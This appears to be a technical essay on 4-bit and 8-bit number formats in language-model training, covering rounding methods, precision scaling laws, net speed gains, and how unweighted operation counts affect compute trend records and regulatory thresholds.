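FP4 has no value between 0 and 0.5, so ordinary rounding turns 0.2 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 with a probability of 40% and into 0 otherwise, which gives 0.2 on average. If a thousand gradients each equal 0.2, their true sum is 200. Ordinary rounding gives a sum of 0, while stochastic rounding gives about 200, typically within about 8. Nvidia uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, where the same small error could otherwise build up over many steps. Blackwell chips can do this rounding in hardware.

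A Hadamard transform spreads a large value over its whole block by adding and subtracting the block's numbers in fixed patterns. For a block of four, it turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), so the shared scale no longer has to cover an 8. If the software transforms both inputs of a multiplication, the answer stays the same. Suppose the other input is (1, 2, 3, 4), which the transform turns into (5, −1, −2, 0). Multiplying the original blocks term by term and adding the products gives 8. Doing the same with the transformed blocks gives 20 − 4 − 8 + 0, which is also 8.

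The transform can also create an outlier, since it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) back into (8, 0, 0, 0). Nvidia therefore flips the signs of some numbers at random first, which makes such a pattern less likely to survive. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* recommends transforming blocks of 16 numbers, and only in the multiplication that produces weight gradients. Stochastic rounding on its own can add enough noise to destabilise training, but *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that spreading the gradients out with the transform first reduces that noise.

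Nvidia gives each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scale so that a weight rounds to the same value throughout a training step. Training uses the rows of each weight matrix to calculate the network's output and the columns to calculate gradients. If weights shared scales along rows for one calculation and along columns for the other, the same weight would round to two different values, and the gradients would be calculated for a different network from the one that produced the output.

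Training failed when Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, so it recommends keeping about 15% of the network in a wider format, mostly the last layers. Nemotron 3 Super also keeps its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, in BF16, and one other type of layer in 8 bits. The master weights stay in FP32, as they did in 2017.

These exceptions reduce the possible speed-up. If 85% of the matrix arithmetic runs at four times the BF16 speed and the rest stays in BF16, the work takes 0.85/4 + 0.15 = 0.36 of the original time. The speed-up is then 2.8-fold instead of fourfold, and steps other than matrix multiplication reduce it further.

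Vanishing gradients are still a problem. When NVIDIA trained identical smaller models on a trillion tokens, the one in NVFP4 had about three times as many zero gradients as the one in BF16. The number returned to normal when NVIDIA switched a partly trained model back to BF16.

Testing a 4-bit method is also slow and expensive. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on models trained for up to a trillion tokens. An 8-billion-weight model with every layer in 4 bits trained normally at first but broke down after 300 billion tokens. Earlier researchers had trained small models this way, but for shorter periods. The ranking of the methods settled only well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at the start.

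A short trial can therefore rule out a bad method but cannot show that a promising one is safe. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit arithmetic to attention and to the calculations that update the weights, but its largest test used 3 billion weights and 64 billion tokens. The experience of Agrusa and colleagues suggests that such a test is too short to predict how a large run would go. The basic method is also still changing. Agrusa and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, got better results after replacing several parts of it, including the square blocks Nvidia had recommended a year earlier.

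To check the 4-bit training of Nemotron 3 Ultra without training the whole model twice, Nvidia's engineers copied the partly trained model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The three tests together used about 1% as many tokens as the full run. When the main run later became unstable, a copy in BF16 did too, which suggests that the 4-bit format was not the cause.

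### Why inference switches sooner

Google's first TPU ran trained networks in 8 bits in 2015, nine years before DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit arithmetic in training. A developer can test a converted model quickly and return to the original if the results are poor, but a training run that fails after two months wastes two months of computing. Inference also needs no gradients, which are among the hardest values to store in a narrow format, and its rounding errors do not alter the weights.

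Older GPUs can also store weights in 4 bits and calculate in 16, so developers don't have to wait for chips with 4-bit arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, the 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra runs this way on Hopper GPUs, which have no FP4 tensor cores. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Wei Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a model with about 120 billion weights, keeps over 90% of them in MXFP4 and fits on one 80 GB GPU. In a 16-bit format, the weights alone would take about 240 GB.

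A model can use 4-bit weights without 4-bit arithmetic having made its training any faster. DeepSeek lists the base versions of its V4 models as FP8 and the finished versions as a mixture of FP4 and FP8. The FP4 comes in after the main training, in a stage that prepares the model for 4-bit inference. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how this works for the expert weights, which make up much of the model:

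1. The software rounds the FP32 master weights to MXFP4.
2. It converts them to FP8, without further loss, and does the multiplications in FP8.
3. It uses the resulting gradients to update the FP32 master weights.

Training makes the model tolerant of 4-bit rounding, but the arithmetic runs at FP8 speed. Wei Huang and colleagues describe this as training "directly in FP4", so a survey based on such descriptions could date the use of 4-bit training arithmetic too early.

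Reinforcement learning includes an inference step that can use FP4. The model generates many answers, then learns from their scores. Generating the answers requires no gradients, so DeepSeek-V4 uses its FP4 weights directly for that step. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, a larger part of training can use narrow formats soon after hardware supports them.

### How gradual adoption hides a doubling

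Suppose a new format doubles training speed at no extra cost. If developers who account for a quarter of all spending switch to it each year, average compute per dollar doubles over four years. That adds 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19% a year, to the growth that would have occurred anyway.

The table compares even adoption with an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The S-shaped curve's shares are invented, except that half of users have switched by the third year, as in Epoch AI's study.

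| Year | Even adoption: share switched | Average speed | Added growth | S-shaped adoption: share switched | Average speed | Added growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.25 | 25% | 5% | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.50 | 20% | 20% | 1.20 | 14% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.75 | 17% | 50% | 1.50 | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.00 | 14% | 80% | 1.80 | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.00 | 0% | 95% | 1.95 | 8% |

Neither case shows a doubling in a single year. If compute per dollar would otherwise grow 33% a year, it grows an average of 58% a year while adoption proceeds evenly, then returns to 33%. If another doubling follows immediately, the faster growth continues, and an observer could easily mistake it for a permanent trend. But going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, which would sustain the faster growth for twelve years.

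The real effect of FP8 is probably smaller, since training in FP8 was only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as in BF16 on the same chips. Spread over four years, that gain adds 7% to 12% a year, which would be hard to see among noisy prices. The V100's tensor cores had eight times the peak speed of its ordinary cores in FP32. A gain that large would still be visible, because it adds 68% a year even when users take four years to adopt it.

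### Jumps for leading developers

A frontier laboratory with one large training run a year either switches the whole run to FP8 or waits for the next one. Its compute per dollar can therefore jump, and an average across developers can hide that jump.

Early adoption by the largest developers would also make average compute per dollar rise faster than Epoch AI's count of models suggests. If the top tenth of models accounted for 80% of spending and switched first to a format that doubles speed, their switch alone would raise the average 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's data, which count each model once, would show only a tenth of models using the new format.

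Early adoption does not guarantee a large gain. Meta's reported switch to FP8 for Llama 4 Behemoth brought no clear increase in delivered speed. Even FP8's usual gain equals only 0.9 to 1.6 years of progress at 33% a year.

A laboratory could gain more by changing its chips and skipping FP8 in the same move. The measured gains for Llama 3 405B, multiplied together, imply that going from H100s in BF16 to GB200s in FP4 would give about three times as much training per dollar. If the purchases were two years apart, the usual trend would have given a factor of 1.8, so the laboratory would be about two years ahead of the trend. That is a real advantage over a competitor that waits, but far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

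No developer other than Nvidia has documented 4-bit pretraining at the scale of Nemotron 3 Ultra, but others may have done it privately. In 2025, Nvidia described NVFP4 training as "still in the research phase" and listed OpenAI, Microsoft AI and Mistral among the organisations it was working with. If one of them has since trained a large model in 4 bits without publishing the details, Epoch AI's method would miss it.

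## What a low-precision operation is worth

Training a given model on given data takes the same number of operations at 4 bits as at 16, so nominal compute, which counts operations, is the same. But if the 4-bit model turns out slightly worse, each of its operations contributed less. Effective compute here weights each operation by how much it contributes to model quality compared with a 16-bit operation. Researchers more often use the term for gains from better algorithms. In that sense, a training method that needs half the arithmetic doubles effective compute, even if every number still has 16 bits.

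The export-control measure TPP sets the worth of a short operation by convention, but training experiments can estimate it.

### Fewer bits act like fewer weights

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its error) from its size and its training data. Their main idea is that rounding makes a model behave as if it had fewer weights:

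*L* = *A* × *N*eff^(−α) + *B* × *D*^(−β) + *E*

*N*eff = *N* × (1 − e^(−*P*w/γw)) × (1 − e^(−*P*a/γa)) × (1 − e^(−*P*kv/γkv))

- *L* is the loss, *N* the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens and *N*eff the effective number of weights.
- *P*w, *P*a and *P*kv are the numbers of bits for the weights, the activations and the attention values that a model stores for earlier tokens.
- γw, γa and γkv describe how sensitive each of these is to rounding. A larger γ means that the model needs more bits.
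- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data.

With many bits, each bracketed factor is close to 1 and nearly every weight counts. The factors are multiplied together because the three kinds of rounding did roughly independent damage.

Kumar and colleagues assume that training compute is proportional to *N* × *D* × *P*, where *P* is the number of bits used throughout. If a developer divides a fixed compute budget optimally between weights and data, the lowest possible loss depends only on *N*eff × *D*. The best precision is therefore the one with the most effective weights per bit. The table shows this ratio, calculated from the published constants, including an offset in each exponent that the formula above omits.

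| Bits | Share of weights that count | Effective compute for the same money, 16 bits = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 0.77 |
| 6 | 61% | 1.64 |
| 7 | 74% | 1.70 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.67 |
| 12 | 97% | 1.30 |
| 16 | 99% | 1 |

Kumar and colleagues report that the optimal precision is 7 to 8 bits, and in their law it does not depend on the size of the compute budget. An 8-bit operation is worth about 83% of a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation about 19%. The last column assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed, although Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that real gains are smaller. At the measured FP8 speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.6 times, 8-bit training would give 1.1 to 1.3 times as much effective compute as 16-bit training.

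These values come from models with 30 to 220 million weights and at most 26 billion tokens, plus some checks on models of up to 1.7 billion weights. The experiments simulated whole-number formats on H100s. They rounded numbers only in the forward pass, which calculates the model's output, and kept the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, in high precision. This probably makes low precision look better than it is, while using whole numbers probably makes it look worse. In larger floating-point tests, the results followed the predicted trend until 4 bits, where floating point did noticeably better than predicted. The 19% is therefore probably too low for FP4.

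### Rounding a finished model

A developer can also train in 16 bits and shorten the weights afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that this does more damage to models trained on more data, perhaps because such models pack more information into each weight. They fit the added loss as

added loss = *C* × (*D*^0.51 / *N*^0.34) × e^(−*P*/0.59)

where *C* is a constant and *P* is the number of bits left in each weight. Doubling the training data raises the damage by about 42%, doubling the model's size lowers it by about 21%, and removing one more bit multiplies it by 5.4.

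Many developers train small models for a long time because small models are cheap to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, though about 20 is usually the best use of a training budget. By the formula, a hundred times as much data makes the damage from shortening the weights ten times as large. Eventually more training makes the model with shortened weights worse, though at 8 bits this would take an unrealistic amount of data. Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight.

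Models already trained in low precision lose less quality when developers reduce their precision further. This supports the decision by DeepSeek-V4's developers to prepare the model for 4-bit weights before finishing its training.

### Later estimates of the best precision

The worth of a low-precision operation depends on the software as well as the number of bits, because better rounding methods can make short numbers more useful. *QuEST* (2025), a method for training with very short weights and activations, moved the best precision to about 4 bits, which did slightly better than 3 bits and consistently better than any higher precision.

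*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from Tencent, replaces the single number of bits with separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and the number of values that share a scale. It is based on 366 training runs, with models of up to 679 million weights trained on up to 100 billion tokens. Its estimate of the best precision rises with the compute budget but stays between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations.

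In the Tencent law, the damage from rounding grows with the amount of data, so more training eventually raises the loss. For a model with a billion weights, this happens at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. But the experiments rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication, and a chip runs at full speed only when both are in the low-precision format. The early turning point in FP4 also looks doubtful as a general prediction. Nvidia has since trained a 12-billion-weight model in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens without reaching a turning point, although the model's larger size and smaller blocks should both delay it.

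*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) rounds both inputs in both passes. In its scaling law, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of weights, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data. For its MXFP4 method, the factors are 0.64 for weights and 0.94 for data, compared with 8-bit training. Their product is 0.60, so a 4-bit operation is worth about 60% of an 8-bit one, and 4-bit training has to run at least 1.66 times as fast as 8-bit training to do as well in the same time.

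Castro and colleagues measured a training speed-up over FP8 of up to about 1.8 times on single layers and blocks of a model. At that speed-up, the Quartet method would gain 8% in effective compute, but at the 1.33-fold speed-up that Nvidia measured on a complete model, it would lose about 20%. Whether 4-bit training gives a net gain therefore depends on the speed-up achieved. These figures don't show that it loses money in practice, because the two factors come from models with only 30 million weights and Nvidia used the more accurate NVFP4 format.

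All these laws except Tencent's allow a developer to make up for rounding with a bigger model or more data. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the damage is permanent. A toy model with one weight, *w*, illustrates the problem. Suppose its loss is (*w* − ¼)², and the software rounds *w* to a whole number before using it:

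1. The best whole number is 0, which gives a loss of 1/16.
2. At 0, the gradient pushes the unrounded weight up. When it reaches ½, the software rounds it to 1.
3. At 1, the gradient is three times as strong and pushes the weight back down.
4. The weight keeps repeating a cycle of three steps at 0 and one at 1. The average loss is 3/16, three times the best possible, however long training lasts.

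Kim and colleagues, who include researchers at Amazon's chip-design group, therefore add a fixed error for each pass. Their law predicted held-out runs with up to 11 times less squared error than earlier laws. As the budget grows, the other parts of the loss shrink and the fixed error matters more. The best precision therefore rises with the budget, which contradicts the constant optimum of 7 to 8 bits.

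Theory doesn't settle whether the error has to be permanent. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified training process with stochastic (random) rounding and concludes that low precision need not create a floor under the loss, although the loss can fall more slowly as compute grows. The permanent error in the toy example comes from always rounding the same number in the same direction, not at random.

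| Law | What it rounds | Best precision | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Whole numbers, forward pass | 7–8 bits | None, unless the model's size cannot change |
| *QuEST* | Weights and activations | About 4 bits | – |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* | Floating point, one input per multiplication | 4–8 bits | Rises slowly |
| Castro and colleagues | MXFP4, both passes | 4 bits beats 8 for many models | Depends on model size and tokens per weight |
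| Kim and colleagues | MXFP8 and NVFP4, both passes | A mixture of 4 and 8 bits | Rises |

All five papers conclude that training needs fewer than 16 bits. They differ on whether 4 bits are enough, mostly, it seems, because they use different rounding methods. Nearly all of their models have fewer than a billion weights, so long training runs on larger models are a better guide to the quality a developer would get.

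### Quality in larger runs

There is little dispute about the value of 8-bit operations. Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *μnit Scaling*, trained models of 1 to 13 billion weights with FP8 in all the hidden linear layers. The models matched the quality of those trained at higher precision, and the runs were up to 33% faster. Castro and colleagues treat FP8 as lossless when they measure how much quality is lost at 4 bits. On this evidence, an FP8 operation is worth nearly as much as a 16-bit one, and more than the 83% from the whole-number fit.

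The most detailed public comparison of 4-bit and 8-bit training is in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. Nvidia trained its 12-billion-parameter model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in the 4-bit format NVFP4 and once mostly in the 8-bit format FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate fell near the end.

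| Benchmark scores | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult general questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual tasks | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The 4-bit model did clearly worse only on coding, and Nvidia suspects that this loss is noise because one of the two coding scores dropped at the last test. With only one run in each format, it is hard to tell whether the loss is real. The 4-bit model also kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained entirely in 4 bits would perform.

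Later runs have come closer to BF16. Agrusa and colleagues used an improved method to train an 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens, and it finished within 1.2% of BF16. A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights finished within 0.81%. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of less than 1% for a model that uses 3 billion weights per token and less than 0.6% for one that uses 8 billion.

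The gap may therefore shrink as models grow. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) also finds that the fitted gap shrinks with compute in models of 10 to 324 million weights, though some of it remains, which would fit a law with one part that shrinks and another that doesn't. But two sizes of Nemotron and a set of very small models are weak evidence about frontier models, and Nvidia has an interest in showing that the gap is small.

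### The net gain from 4-bit training

A loss gap of 1.5% sounds trivial, but the last few percent of loss are expensive to remove. If a format makes training *s* times as fast but needs a fraction *x* more tokens to reach the same loss, then

net gain = *s* / (1 + *x*)

Suppose 4-bit training doubles delivered speed but needs 36% more tokens. The net gain is a factor of 2/1.36 = 1.47, and it would vanish if training needed 100% more tokens. In general, if low precision multiplies speed by *s*, it breaks even when the fractional increase in tokens is *s* − 1.

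The published 36% figure compares two 4-bit formats. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, an 8-billion-weight model needed 1.36 trillion tokens in MXFP4 to match what it achieved with one trillion in NVFP4. The formats run at the same peak speed, so an MXFP4 operation is worth about a quarter less than an NVFP4 operation.

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how many more tokens low-precision training needs to match BF16. After a trillion tokens, the loss was about 2.5% above BF16's in MXFP4 and 1.5% above it in NVFP4, so removing one percentage point of the gap took 36% more tokens. If each further point takes the same proportion of extra tokens, NVFP4 would need 1.36^1.5 = 1.59 times as many tokens to match BF16. The table applies this rate to several published gaps. It uses three speeds: an assumed doubling; 1.7 times, the low end of the 1.7 to 2.1 times implied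 by Nvidia's tests of FP8 and FP4; and the gain of about 20% over BF16 in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-weight model trained in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens.

| Loss gap to BF16 | Extra tokens needed | Net gain at 2 times the speed | At 1.7 times | At 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (MXFP4) | 116% | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 1.5% (NVFP4, Nvidia's 2025 method) | 59% | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.76 |
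| 1.2% (Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion weights) | 45% | 1.38 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 0.6% (larger Nemotron 3 model) | 20% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The rate comes from one model, and applying it to the others is a guess, especially for the mixture-of-experts model in the last row. If some of the error is permanent, closing the gap would take more extra tokens than the table shows, and might not be possible at all.

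The table may also understate what low-precision operations are worth. A developer who cares about benchmark scores might need few extra tokens, since most scores hardly fell. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 while the learning rate falls reduces the gap, and *Dory1.0-4B* likewise finished training in BF16. The switch gives up some speed, but only for part of the run.

A faster way of running low-precision arithmetic can take longer to reach the same loss. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of running NVFP4. The fastest processed 32,500 tokens per second on each GPU, 18% more than Nvidia's standard software, but its final loss was 2.69% above BF16's, compared with 1.34% for the standard software. At the rate above, closing that difference would take about 50% more tokens, far more than the 18% speed-up could offset.

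Nvidia's 2025 FP4 method delivers 1.7 to 2.1 times the speed of BF16, for a net gain of 1.07 to 1.32 times. At a growth rate of 33% a year, that gain equals between three months and a year of progress. If each FP4 operation counted as a full BF16 operation, the fourfold increase in peak speed would equal almost five years of progress.

### What plain counts do to records and rules

Epoch AI's records of training compute count operations without weighting them by number format. Epoch AI uses two main methods to estimate the count. One multiplies 6 by the number of weights and the number of tokens. For Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model, this gives 6 × 12 billion × 10 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, whether the format is FP8 or NVFP4. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilization.

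The hardware method requires knowing the number format, because peak speed depends on it. If a developer trains in FP8 at 1.6 times the BF16 speed and an analyst assumes BF16 at its usual utilization, the analyst will miss more than a third of the operations. This error could be common, since Epoch AI could identify the training format for only about a third of notable models.

Some laws also count operations without weighting them by precision. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, whatever the length of the numbers. Read literally, this threshold leaves out integer arithmetic. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included it, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", but still counted a 4-bit operation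 the same as a 64-bit one. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. US export controls, by contrast, weighted operations by the length of the numbers.

A developer can't avoid such a threshold by training the same model in a shorter format, because the number of operations stays the same. But a shorter format can take a developer with a fixed budget over the threshold. Suppose a company's chips can perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations in BF16 in the time available. If NVFP4 doubles delivered speed, the company can perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU threshold. With a 59% token penalty, its model would be about as good as one trained with 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 16 bits, which is below the threshold.

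The switch from 16 to 8 bits has little effect on the trend in nominal training compute. Even if an 8-bit operation is worth only 83% of a 16-bit one, a complete switch would inflate the count by a factor of just 1.2. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grows at least fourfold a year, and at a fourfold rate, a factor of 1.2 is about seven weeks of growth. If developers switch gradually over four years, recorded growth of 4 times a year would correspond to effective growth of 3.8 times. Assuming the wrong format causes a larger error, about four months of growth.

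Compute per dollar grows much more slowly, so the same discount matters more. At 33% growth a year, a factor of 1.2 takes more than seven months. If the 60% estimate from Castro and colleagues is right, counting operations without a discount overstates progress by 1.8 years for a switch from 8 bits to 4.
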